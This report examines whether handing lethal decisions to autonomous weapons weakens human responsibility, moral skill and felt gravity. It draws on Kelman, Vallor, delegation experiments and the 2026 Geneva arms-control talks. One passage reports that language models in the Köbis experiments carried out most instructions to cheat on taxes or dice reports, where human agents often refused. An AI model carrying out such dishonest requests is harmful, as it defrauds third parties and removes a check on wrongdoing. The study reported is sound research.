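# Human moral agency and the burden of killing as reasons to keep human deciders

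## What the objection says and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Governments, churches, lawyers and philosophers have argued about such weapons for more than a decade. Much of the argument is about whether the weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian, and who is responsible when it kills the wrong person. Another objection concerns the people who use the weapon. It holds that someone who lets a machine choose whom to kill loses something of moral importance, and that this loss is a reason to keep humans making that choice. Critics raise a similar objection to machines that would sentence offenders.

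### One strike, decided in two ways

A man drives a pickup truck along a track at dusk. An army has good grounds to believe he is carrying rockets to a launch site. In one version of the case, an officer watches the truck through the camera of an aircraft she is flying from a distant base. The truck stops and a boy climbs in, so she holds her fire. Ten minutes later the boy gets out at a farm gate. She waits until he is well clear of the road, then launches a missile that kills the driver.

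In the other version, the officer set up a weapon that morning. She gave it an area to patrol, the hours to operate and a description of the vehicles to attack, and then turned to other work. The weapon's sensors detect the truck. Its software registers a second occupant, delays the attack until he has gone, and then launches the missile. The same driver dies at the same minute and the boy lives. The officer learns of the death only if she reads the log the next day.

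The deaths are identical, but in the first version a person made a choice about this driver, and in the second nobody did. The officer with the autonomous weapon chose to activate it in that place for those hours. But as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains, the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. In what follows, the *decider* is the person who chooses, in a particular case, whether to kill or punish someone. *Delegation* means handing that choice to a machine, so that no person makes it case by case.

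The pair of strikes raises two questions about dignity. The first is whether the army wrongs the driver by having a machine kill him, beyond any wrong in killing him at all. People who answer yes point out that he died because he matched a description, and that no one considered him as a person. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) gives the example of a swarm of drones instructed to kill everyone in a red sweater, or everyone who speaks a certain language. The second question is what happens to the officer and others in her profession when they no longer make this choice.

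Critics often object to delegating lethal decisions on two grounds at once, the dignity of the person killed and the effect on the person who would otherwise decide. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that Pope Francis and Pope Leo XIV have each argued that surrendering these decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and insulates politicians and military leaders from the moral weight of what they do. But one objection can apply without the other. If an army requires a person to press a button for every target, and she presses it three hundred times a shift without looking, each target has had a human decision in some formal sense, but she is hardly a decider. Conversely, an officer who delegates the decision to strike a driver carrying rockets has given up the choice, whether or not the driver has any complaint. The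 objection examined here concerns what happens to the decider, so an appeal to the dignity of the person killed cannot settle it.

### The weapons and the people near them

In this report, a *drone* is a remotely piloted aircraft whose human crew chooses when to fire, so the aircraft in the first version is a drone and not an autonomous weapon. The USCCB, the conference of Catholic bishops in the United States, makes the same distinction between drones under remote human control and systems that search for targets by a programmed profile. Drone crews kill from a great distance but still make the decision themselves, so their experience shows the effects of distance on a person more directly than the effects of delegating the decision to a machine.

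The *human on the loop* falls between the two. This person supervises a machine and can veto its actions but does not initiate them. Suppose the weapon finds the truck, puts its picture on the officer's screen and starts a twenty-second countdown. The driver will die unless she cancels the attack in that time. It is hard to say whether doing nothing amounts to deciding. The answer depends largely on how many such pictures she sees in an hour and what she can learn from each.

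It is uncertain how far armies have already moved along this range. The AI-assisted weapons that have struck targets in Ukraine and Gaza remain under remote human control, according to NPR. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few instances, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), but Anews cautions that public information does not always establish how much a human took part in a given attack. The change can also be gradual. Operators in Ukraine increasingly set a task for a group of aircraft instead of flying each by hand, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, although manufacturers expect a person to keep making the decision to strike.

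### What the decider is supposed to have

*Moral agency* is the capacity to judge what is right, to act or refrain on that judgement, and to answer for the result. The officer flying the drone used all three capacities. She judged that the boy's presence made an attack wrong, held her fire for that reason, and could explain herself to an inquiry afterwards. The officer who delegated has the same capacities but no occasion to use the first two on this driver. Delegation does not immediately destroy moral agency, so anyone who says that it damages agency must also argue either that the capacities weaken when people do not use them, or that using them on decisions of this kind has a value of its own.

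Answering for a result can mean accountability or authorship, and confusing the two can muddle the objection. *Accountability* is being the person whom a law or institution may call to answer for an outcome. *Authorship* is regarding an outcome as one's own doing, whether or not one has to answer for it. An army could make an officer accountable by regulation for every strike her weapon carries out. She might accept the regulation, read the log, and still not feel like the author of the driver's death, thinking of it as something that happened on her watch, much as a harbour master thinks of a collision. A soldier can also have authorship without accountability, if an inquiry has cleared him and no one may question him again, but he still thinks for the rest of his life that he killed a man. The distinction matters for proposed remedies because a rule can make someone accountable but can't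 in the same way make them regard the outcome as their own doing.

A *virtue* is a settled disposition to see, feel and act well in some area of life. A merciful person, for example, notices the chance to spare someone and is moved to take it. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people acquire virtues by practice. *Moral skill* is the practised part of a virtue, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and to act well on it. The officer's attention to the boy and her patience at the farm gate are small examples. *Moral deskilling* is the loss of moral skill because a technology removes occasions to practise it. *Felt gravity* is the decider's experience of killing or punishing someone as a grave act. It differs from skill because a person can feel it and still decide badly, or decide well and feel very little of it.

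Felt gravity can also harm the decider. *Moral injury* is lasting distress from acts that violate one's deep moral beliefs. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, introduced the idea in *Achilles in Vietnam* (1994). He attributed the injury to a betrayal of what was right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes were high, which damaged the soldier's trust and character. *Moral Injury and Moral Repair in War Veterans* (2009), by Brett Litz and colleagues, focuses on the soldier's own conduct. On this account, a person may suffer moral injury by carrying out such acts, failing to prevent them, witnessing them or learning about them. This account is the relevant one for deciders because it covers an officer who fires and later comes to believe that she should not have.

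Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) but differs from it. A PTSD diagnosis requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, followed by symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and a constant state of alarm. It does not depend on whether anyone did wrong. Moral injury begins with the person's own judgement of an act, and its characteristic feelings are guilt, shame and loss of trust. Psychiatric manuals do not list it as a disorder in its own right. An earthquake survivor may have PTSD without moral injury, while the officer at her distant base, who was never in danger, may have moral injury without PTSD if she finds out that the driver was a farmer carrying pipes. Moral injury can count both for and against the objection, because it is some evidence that deciders feel the gravity of killing and also a harm that delegation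 might spare them.

### The three claimed losses

The losses that critics attribute to delegation are these:

- **Responsibility.** When no person chooses the particular target, no one stands behind that death as its author, and there may be no one whom a court or a commander can fairly hold to account.
- **Moral skill.** People who stop making such choices lose the ability to make them well, an argument that the philosopher Shannon Vallor has developed under the name of moral deskilling.
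- **Felt gravity.** Once nobody has to experience a killing as a grave thing to do, people order killings more readily and with less thought.

These claims need different kinds of support. Responsibility could be lost completely in a single strike, and most of the dispute about that claim is over what responsibility requires. The claim about moral skill is a prediction that a profession will lose it over years. The claim about felt gravity is psychological, and it concerns people higher in the chain of command than the other claims do. The popes' worry, as Human Rights Watch reports it, is about politicians and military leaders, most of whom never fired the weapons themselves.

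### Why assume that the machine is better

Many people oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the weapons to make terrible mistakes. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told NPR that the technology cannot read context as a human being does, and so may fail to distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or trying to surrender. This worry is serious and may well be right about present systems. For the sake of argument, however, the rest of this report assumes that the machine makes fewer wrongful decisions than the people it replaces and, in particular, that it kills fewer innocent people.

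Assuming that the machine kills fewer innocent people than human crews do isolates the question of whether the losses to the decider are enough reason to keep human deciders. If the machine killed more, that would already be a sufficient reason to keep the crews, whatever delegation does to them. Suppose instead that in a thousand strikes human crews wrongly kill forty people and the machine wrongly kills twenty-five. Someone who still wants human deciders must then say what is worth fifteen lives. Whether anything about the decider could be worth that many is the hardest question the objection faces.

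The assumption is also not absurd. Remarks on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe service members as imperfect and "sometimes tired, scared, angry", but add that they still bear the moral responsibility for their lethal decisions. Fear and fatigue don't distort a machine's aim, but a machine also bears no moral responsibility, so the remarks offer both a reason to use machines and a reason to keep human deciders.

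The assumption is about results. Investigators can look at a strike afterwards and ask whether the dead were combatants and whether the harm to civilians was excessive, by the standards they already apply to human crews. A machine could do better by those standards without judging anything, just as a thermostat can keep a room at the right temperature without feeling cold. The assumption is therefore coherent even if judging whether an attack is right is not something a machine can do more or less accurately.

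### Where the debate stood in November 2026

The most prominent recent statement of the objection appears in Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. He signed it on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's notice of publication, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In a passage quoted by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), he denies that moral judgement reduces to calculation, because it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that it is impermissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

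That short list covers both questions about dignity. Recognition of the other as a person is owed to the driver, while conscience and personal responsibility belong to the officer. The conclusion also applies beyond war, since a death sentence is lethal and irreversible too. Elsewhere in the letter, Human Rights Watch reports, Leo asks for human control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", and for responsibility to be clearly defined at every stage from design to use. Clearly defined responsibilities would secure accountability. The requirement that control be "self-aware" goes further and comes closer to authorship, because it concerns the state of mind of the person in control.

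Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have meanwhile been arguing about whether to write new law. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Their review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement on two more years of work. A group of governmental experts will develop an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, then recommend what legal form it should take. Anews notes that the options could include a binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states settled on a weaker mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

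The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Pope had all called for binding rules before the conference. So had the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, and campaigners including Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year, according to RBC-Ukraine, which relayed reporting by the *Guardian*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Washington proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines instead. In a United Nations vote on 29 October, 163 states supported a resolution urging negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states abstained,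 including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

Some governments' positions are harder to determine. NPR counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. RBC-Ukraine lists both, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among states that preferred a non-binding deal. Part of the explanation may be that calling for human control is easier than accepting a treaty. Excélsior reports that France was one of 50 countries that on 22 October called human control over the use of force urgent. The same newspaper reports that China favours a binding instrument once conditions have "matured".

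The experts' mandate mainly covers how existing humanitarian law, which protects civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, applies to these weapons. It has little to do with the moral life of the person who fires. One disputed clause did concern that person. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations at an earlier session in Geneva removed from the draft a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The clause would have kept someone looking at each target, though it could not have guaranteed that she had the time, the information or the will to refuse.

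## How handing over the decision weakens responsibility

People who delegate strikes to an autonomous weapon still make choices that lead to each death, but critics argue that nobody bears the burden of these choices as a drone crew bears the burden of deciding to fire. They say responsibility weakens through a series of causes, most of which predate computers.

### From a choice to a rule

An officer flying a drone decides whether to kill a particular driver now, while a commander who approves a *target profile*, the description of the people or objects that a weapon may attack, decides whether to kill drivers of a certain kind in a district until morning. The commander may think about her decision more carefully than a tired drone crew can. But she cannot consider anything about a particular driver that the profile leaves out, because she approves it before there is a particular driver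 to consider.

The commander may not know exactly what she has approved. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of systematic killing, Renic and Schwarz (2023) explain that engineers train such software on labelled images and that it then expresses a match as a percentage. She may have approved attacks on trucks carrying rockets, but the software responds to a pattern of pixels that usually goes with such trucks, and possibly no one in her unit could describe that pattern.

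Armies also divide the work. One team chooses the training images, another sets the percentage at which the weapon may fire, a lawyer reviews the profile, the commander approves it and an operator switches the weapon on. Each job has its own standards, and none of the jobs is to kill the driver. Prisons divide executions among a team for a related reason.

The people who remain near the weapon may then be less likely to object. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and Renic and Schwarz think it is especially strong when an operator has seconds to act and cannot see how the software reached its result. They quote an American general, John Murray, who asked in 2021 whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions about which robots in a swarm to engage, and whether a human in the loop was necessary. Israeli intelligence officers have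 described their army using Lavender, software that listed suspected militants in Gaza, with similar haste.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies two concepts from research on human organisations to AI. A steep *authority gradient*, a large gap in standing or experience, can keep junior people from voicing concerns. People who accept an authority also develop a *zone of indifference*, a range of instructions that they carry out without moral scrutiny. A bad instruction can therefore pass through a chain of such people without anyone challenging it.

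It is less clear whether machines have any special authority. *Robots in the moral loop* cites research in which people obeyed robots in positions of authority about as much as they obeyed humans in those positions. In a doctoral dissertation at Regensburg, Wolff found that moral advice from an AI swayed people's choices in nine life-and-death dilemmas about as much as human advice did. This evidence suggests that people defer to machines about as readily as to other people. The pace of the work may matter more, since it can leave an operator no time to develop doubts.

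### Kelman's three processes

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Kelman published an account of how ordinary people come to take part in mass killing. He thought that hatred of the victims mattered but was not the main cause, and he named three processes that weaken the usual inhibitions against violence.

*Authorization* occurs when a legitimate authority orders, encourages or tacitly approves the violence. Subordinates leave the moral question to their superiors, who refer it to still higher authorities or to a goal that seems to override ordinary morality. *Routinization* leaves people with fewer decisions to make, and so fewer occasions to raise the question again. They attend to the details of a task instead of its meaning. *Dehumanization* deprives the victims of their standing as human beings, so moral rules no longer seem to protect them.

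Renic and Schwarz find all three in autonomous weapons, with some changes. In Kelman's account of authorization, subordinates deferred to a superior, whereas the users of an autonomous weapon defer to software that seems neutral and better informed than they are. A general can defer to it as much as an operator can. Routinization occurs at the screen, where the operator attends to procedure, and across the organisation, where different people write the code and set the parameters. Dehumanization is present from the start, since the software classifies the driver as an object of a certain type.

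In war it often remains uncertain whether someone is a legitimate target, and Renic and Schwarz argue that this uncertainty leaves room for ethical reasoning, because a person who is unsure has a reason to stop and think. Software turns the uncertainty into a percentage, and nobody has to stop and think once that percentage passes the threshold.

Kelman was explaining massacres, whereas an army could restrict an autonomous weapon to lawful targets. Renic and Schwarz accept this and deny that using such weapons is morally equivalent to massacre. They argue that the same processes, in a milder form, gradually weaken restraints that soldiers also need in a lawful war.

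### Degrading the person who kills

Many critics say that autonomous weapons dehumanize the target. Renic and Schwarz add that these weapons also degrade the killer. They again follow Kelman, who wrote that a perpetrator who obeys without question and works by routine "is not an independent actor making judgments and choices". Such a person may feel perfectly well, but he has lost the standing of someone who judges for himself and acts on that judgement.

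In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz defines moral agency as the capacity to *take* responsibility as well as to have it. In her view, taking responsibility requires room to reflect on one's own position and on the people one's decision affects. A commander who accepts the blame an inquiry assigns to her, but never had room to reflect in this way, has done only part of what a moral agent does.

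The American war in Vietnam is one historical example. Robert McNamara, a former Ford Motor Company executive who became secretary of defense, believed that enough data would make war rational and controllable. The body count became the statistic that mattered. Commanders wanted as many enemy dead as possible, and soldiers defined the enemy so broadly that anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing might count. Wayne Smith, an American medic, recalled that the system gave soldiers an incentive to kill and wrecked their values. Many of these soldiers pulled the trigger themselves, but their superiors had already defined success as a high body count.

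The other example is the United States' programme of targeted killing by drone. Officials first justified it as a response to confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but according to Renic and Schwarz, the standard slipped as strikes became routine. An American intelligence source said that staff tracking a man stopped using his name and thought of him as a "selector", the intelligence term for an identifier such as a phone number. Barack Obama said in 2020 that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind everyone involved that it was not target practice. Renic and Schwarz note that the dehumanization was mainly among policymakers, while many accounts of the strikes describe them as intimate and distressing.

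Both examples fit poorly with an objection to delegation, because people chose when to fire in Vietnam and in the drone programme, and their presence did not prevent the degradation. The examples support a claim about killing by category and quota, whoever or whatever selects the final target. Renic and Schwarz largely concede this when they say that autonomous weapons accelerate an old problem. To justify keeping human deciders, they also need the premise that a person making the final decision can sometimes resist the system and a machine cannot. Part of their case rests on the errors they expect the software to make, which matter little if one assumes that the machine kills fewer innocent people.

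### Accountability without authorship

Suppose a colonel approves a target profile for an autonomous weapon on a stretch of border. The profile covers pickup trucks with one occupant and long tubes in the back, driving without lights towards a certain ridge. A lawyer has reviewed it, and army regulations make the colonel answerable for every strike under it. Over three weeks the weapon kills eleven drivers. Ten were carrying rockets, and one, the seventh to die, was a farmer carrying irrigation pipes.

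At the inquiry the colonel openly explains the intelligence behind the profile, the tests she relied on and the rate of error she accepted. If she was careless, she will lose her command. There is no gap in accountability here, since the army knew from the beginning whom it would call. But when the farmer's brother asks why she killed the farmer, she can't give the kind of answer he wants. She can tell him why the army attacked trucks like the farmer's, but she was asleep when the missile struck, and she never saw this truck or wondered whether the tubes were pipes.

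The engineer set a threshold, and the operator switched on the weapon at the scheduled hour. Both can truthfully say that they did not choose this man's death, and perhaps nobody will remember it as something they did. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may explain such harms by saying that "the system decided". A drone crew could have made the same mistake and killed the same farmer, but someone in the crew would know that they had taken the tubes for rockets and fired.

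People's sense of having done something does not always match their share of the work. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot with a relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, felt immense guilt about it. In 1959 the philosopher Günther Anders wrote to him about people whom others use "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they cannot imagine. Eatherly fitted that description, yet he felt as guilty as if he had carried out the bombing himself. The colonel might feel the same guilt about the farmer.

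### Baker's reply, and where responsibility goes

Deane Baker, who wrote *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), denies that anyone has handed over a decision. As Renic and Schwarz report his view, an autonomous weapon is an instrument that reflects the intentions of the people who choose to use it, and a human being always makes the decision to kill. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller likewise holds that these weapons only execute targeting rules that people gave them.

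Older weapons make the reply plausible. An artillery officer who shells a wood does not know who is in it, and a soldier who lays a mine may be at home when it goes off. Nobody thinks the shell or the mine decided anything, and few people would excuse either man because he had no particular victim in mind. If the colonel's weapon is a more discriminating mine, then she killed the farmer, and the fact that she was asleep does not excuse her.

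Renic and Schwarz call such observations true but incomplete. Engineers train these systems instead of writing out every rule, so a weapon may act on a pattern nobody intended. They also quote Thompson Chengeta, who argues that people who design a machine to make all the critical decisions have delegated the responsibility for legal and ethical judgements. Much of this dispute is about what "decide" means, but no person judged the farmer's case, whichever side is right.

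In ordinary cases responsibility moves up the chain of command, and what people are responsible for also changes. If tests show that the weapon wrongly kills twenty-five people in every thousand strikes, a commander who approves a thousand strikes knows roughly how many innocent people will die, though not which ones, and a court can fairly ask her to justify the number. She is responsible for an error rate, whereas a drone crew would have been responsible for the death of a particular person. A few senior people now hold the responsibility that was once spread across dozens of crews. That could even strengthen accountability, because investigators would have fewer people to question and a written profile to question them about.

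The philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a harder case, in which the weapon does something that neither its designers nor its commander could have foreseen. Blaming any of them would then seem unfair. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, though the philosopher John Danaher thinks some gaps are worth having. The size of the gap depends on what people could have known. If the software confuses pipes with rockets in the rain, and no one tested it in the rain, someone was negligent. If good testing would not have revealed the fault, perhaps nobody is to blame, but a careful drone crew can also kill the wrong man without being at fault. To make fewer wrongful decisions overall, a machine would have to make few of these unforeseeable ones.

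Responsibility can also shift down to operators. *Who is controlling whom?* warns that human operators who keep the power to decide may become "moral scapegoats" for an AI system's mistakes. An inquiry can more easily find the operator who had twenty seconds to veto a strike than the engineer who set the threshold two years earlier. An army that keeps an operator in place so that a human remains responsible may therefore only be providing someone to punish.

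Baker's reply is therefore strong against the claim that nobody is accountable. It is weaker on authorship, because arguing that the colonel made the decision may not make her see the farmer's death as her own doing. Baker could answer that the colonel ought to see it that way, and that the army should train her to. Psychologists would need to study whether training can do this, and whether delegation weakens the sense of authorship in the first place.

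### Cheating through a machine

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *moral disengagement* for the ways people switch off the self-condemnation that normally keeps them from doing what they think is wrong. They tell themselves that someone else is responsible, or that everyone is a little responsible. They may look away from the consequences, or think of the victims as less than human. The list overlaps with Kelman's, but Bandura wanted to explain how people can do harm and still think well of themselves. A machine might make that easier if it lets a person get a bad result without quite asking for it.

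Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with dice. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting sixes earned the most. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine through one of three interfaces. In the second, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first study.

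| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly inflated or an all-sixes dataset | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

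Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may exaggerate the last figure. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

These interfaces correspond roughly to ways of instructing a weapon. The rules are like an exact target profile, the datasets are like the labelled images on which engineers train a classifier, and the dial is like an order to stop the rocket fire from a district with acceptable losses. Honesty fell most where participants had to specify least. But it also fell among those who wrote exact rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not anticipated. Someone who tells the machine to report a six whenever the roll is a two knows what she is asking for, so vagueness cannot explain that part of the drop. Perhaps people find it easier to do wrong once, in advance and in general,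 than case by case.

Later studies in the series suggest that delegating to anyone, human or machine, may account for a good part of the effect. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for cheating about a quarter of the time, and there was no evidence that they asked for more of it from machines than from human agents. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, people instructing a machine intended it to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than people instructing a human agent did (85.0%).

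Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% of them in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. A person who delegates to a machine therefore loses a subordinate who might have refused.

Köbis and colleagues infer from participants' behaviour that delegation lowers the moral burden. They did not directly show that it reduced guilt, because they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about moral emotions at the end of each study. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis calls for ways of delegating that reduce moral disengagement, with interfaces that make it harder to hide behind the machine.

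The experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* measured responsibility more directly. Participants decided how much money to transfer to another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. These are correlations, because participants chose whether to use the AI. But selfishness does not easily explain the lower transfers, since people with more generous dispositions were more likely to involve the AI.

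### Orders, shocks and the sense of agency

In Stanley Milgram's experiments, most volunteers gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and they claimed they were only following orders. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* points out that people may say this to escape blame, so recent studies use an indirect measure. When people press a key voluntarily and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they judge the interval to be shorter than when they act involuntarily. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects.

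Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander ordered the agent to give the victim painful shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The commanders' sense of agency fell too, so the orders did not simply shift it from agent to commander. Critics of delegation fear this outcome, in which several people cause a harm and none of them feels responsible for it.

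Military life may also weaken the sense of agency. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared 39 civilian students with 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, all of them men. Each participant could shock a partner for money, choosing freely in one condition and following the experimenter's orders in the other. Orders reduced the students' sense of agency but not the cadets', because the cadets' was already low when they chose freely.

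The researchers then tested 28 first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years of officer training, and 27 privates. The first-year cadets and the privates again showed no difference in their sense of agency between choosing and obeying. The senior cadets, like the civilians, had a stronger sense of agency when they were free to choose. Caspar and colleagues suggest that years of obedience weaken the sense of agency and that officer training may restore it, because the training stresses accountability for one's own acts and those of subordinates.

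If that is right, an army has some way to make people who are accountable for an act see it as their own, and it might train the colonel to regard the farmer's death as hers. But the evidence is thin. The researchers compared different people at each stage of training rather than following the same people through it, and even the senior cadets had a weaker sense of agency when they acted under orders.

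Time estimates are also a questionable measure of the sense of agency. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports that, in a study of civilians and officer cadets, these estimates indicated a lower sense of agency when people disobeyed an order than when they obeyed. Yet refusing an order seems like a clear case of acting for oneself. Either the sense of agency doesn't work as expected, or the estimates also reflect something else.

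### When people feel more responsible with a machine

Some findings go against the objection. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, tested 48 people in three roles: commanding a human agent, commanding a robot that pressed the shock button, and relaying the experimenter's orders to a human agent. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome, averaging 86.2% with the robot, 75.6% with the human agent and 55.8% when relaying orders. They ordered about 22 out of 60 shocks whether they commanded the robot or the human agent. Time estimates, which were usable for only 28 people, showed no difference between the roles.

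Commanders of the robot perhaps felt more responsible because they had no other person to share the responsibility with. But they chose every shock, and the robot pressed whichever button they selected. In that respect, the robot resembles a drone's missile more than an autonomous weapon. The experiment suggests that automation need not weaken felt responsibility as long as a person decides each case, but it did not test what happens when the person stops deciding.

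Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied cases where the machine shared in the judgement itself. In four studies with between 296 and 602 participants each, people read about a bank team that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. The team consisted of either two people or a person and an AI. Participants who imagined themselves on the team rated their own responsibility higher with an AI teammate than with a human one, at 47.8 versus 40.8 out of 100 in one study and 55.6 versus 45.3 in another. People who judged someone else's responsibility also tended to rate it higher when that person's teammate was an AI.

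Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits set by people, so they thought the human was the one with discretion and assigned the human more of the responsibility. This is good evidence that involving a machine does not always give people an excuse. However, participants were judging imagined mistakes that they had not made themselves, and the researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they had not publicly fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

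Their explanation also gives a reason to expect the opposite result with autonomous weapons. A loan officer with an AI teammate can question or override it in each case, but the colonel has no say over the individual truck once the weapon is active. If people assign responsibility according to who seems to have discretion, she may feel less responsible than a drone crew would.

### From cents and shocks to killing

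None of these experiments comes close to killing, and no ethical experiment could. Participants in the dice studies could gain at most 25 cents by lying. The victims in the shock studies had consented, felt only brief pain and took their own turn at giving the orders or the shocks. The cadets in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* played drone operators on an imaginary battlefield, where they weighed an attack against the risk of collateral damage.

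It is hard to know whether people excuse themselves more or less readily for killing than for gaining a few cents dishonestly. Someone who has killed a man may be unable to dismiss the act as easily, and Eatherly's guilt is a reason not to assume otherwise. But the prospect of heavier guilt also gives people a stronger motive to look for an excuse.

The temptation also differs, because participants in the dice studies knew that the profitable report was false, whereas a colonel who approves a lawful profile is not cheating and gains nothing from the farmer's death. The dice studies give some reason to worry about a closer parallel, a colonel under pressure to stop the rockets who loosens the profile and tells herself that the weapon will distinguish rockets from pipes.

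Neither line of research tests the colonel's situation. People in the dice studies set a rule for a machine to apply, but there was no victim, while people in the shock studies hurt someone but chose or obeyed one shock at a time. To test his situation, researchers would have to let people set a rule under which a machine later hurts someone they did not pick, and then ask them whether they had hurt that person.

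## How moral skill may be lost: Vallor's deskilling argument

The colonel who approved the target profile may have spent years as a junior officer deciding whether to fire on particular people. Her successor in twenty years may never have made such a decision, if autonomous weapons have made them throughout his career. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argued that an army of officers without that experience would have lost something important, even if its weapons made fewer mistakes than people do.

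### The argument step by step

Vallor builds on Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. Someone learning to be honest, for example, begins by following an honest person's example and gradually learns whom to tell the truth to, when, and how much. Such skill falls short of virtue, because a person can have it and use it unreliably, or only for selfish reasons, but nobody can have the virtue without it. Applied to soldiers, the argument runs as follows:

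1. A soldier cannot have virtues such as compassion, courage and honour in war without moral skill in the use of force.
2. Soldiers acquire this skill only by making such decisions repeatedly, learning from their successes and mistakes, and taking correction from people who already have it.
3. Autonomous weapons take over the decisions on which soldiers would have practised.
4. Unless armed forces provide other practice, soldiers' moral skill will therefore decline, and their virtue with it.
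5. This decline is a loss even if the machines' decisions are as good as the soldiers' or better.

The word "deskilling" comes from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who argued in 1974 that automation and modern management were stripping skilled workers of their craft. Sociologists later used the idea less, partly because computers freed many people from filing and copying to do more demanding work. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it. She also accepts that an army could deskill its officers without machines, by making them follow decision trees and legal templates instead of thinking.

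Vallor argues that moral skill matters most when there is no time to reflect, because a morally skilled person sees the right course quickly, without working it out from principles. This is her reply to the objection that soldiers rarely have time to reflect on a decision to fire. She adds that keeping any military operation from descending into chaos takes a great deal of moral knowledge, and that rules of engagement, the orders that limit when soldiers may fire, are useless if no one can apply them well.

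### Two reasons to regret the loss

Vallor thinks that moral skill is valuable in itself, as handicraft is. Many people regret the decline of craft skills even when factory goods are just as good, because they value the human ability to make beautiful and useful things. In her view moral skill is far more valuable than craft, so it would be worse for people to lose the ability to fight morally, however well machines did it for them.

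The comparison is weaker when the skill is deciding whom to kill. If war ended, soldiers would lose that skill, and hardly anyone would regret the loss. The skill seems valuable only as long as people have to make these decisions, and with autonomous weapons they would no longer have to. Vallor could answer that the value lies in a wider capacity for compassion and restraint, which soldiers happen to exercise in war. But people also exercise it in families, hospitals and schools, so autonomous weapons would remove only a small part of the practice. Automation most threatens the skills that are most specific to war, and those are the hardest to value for their own sake.

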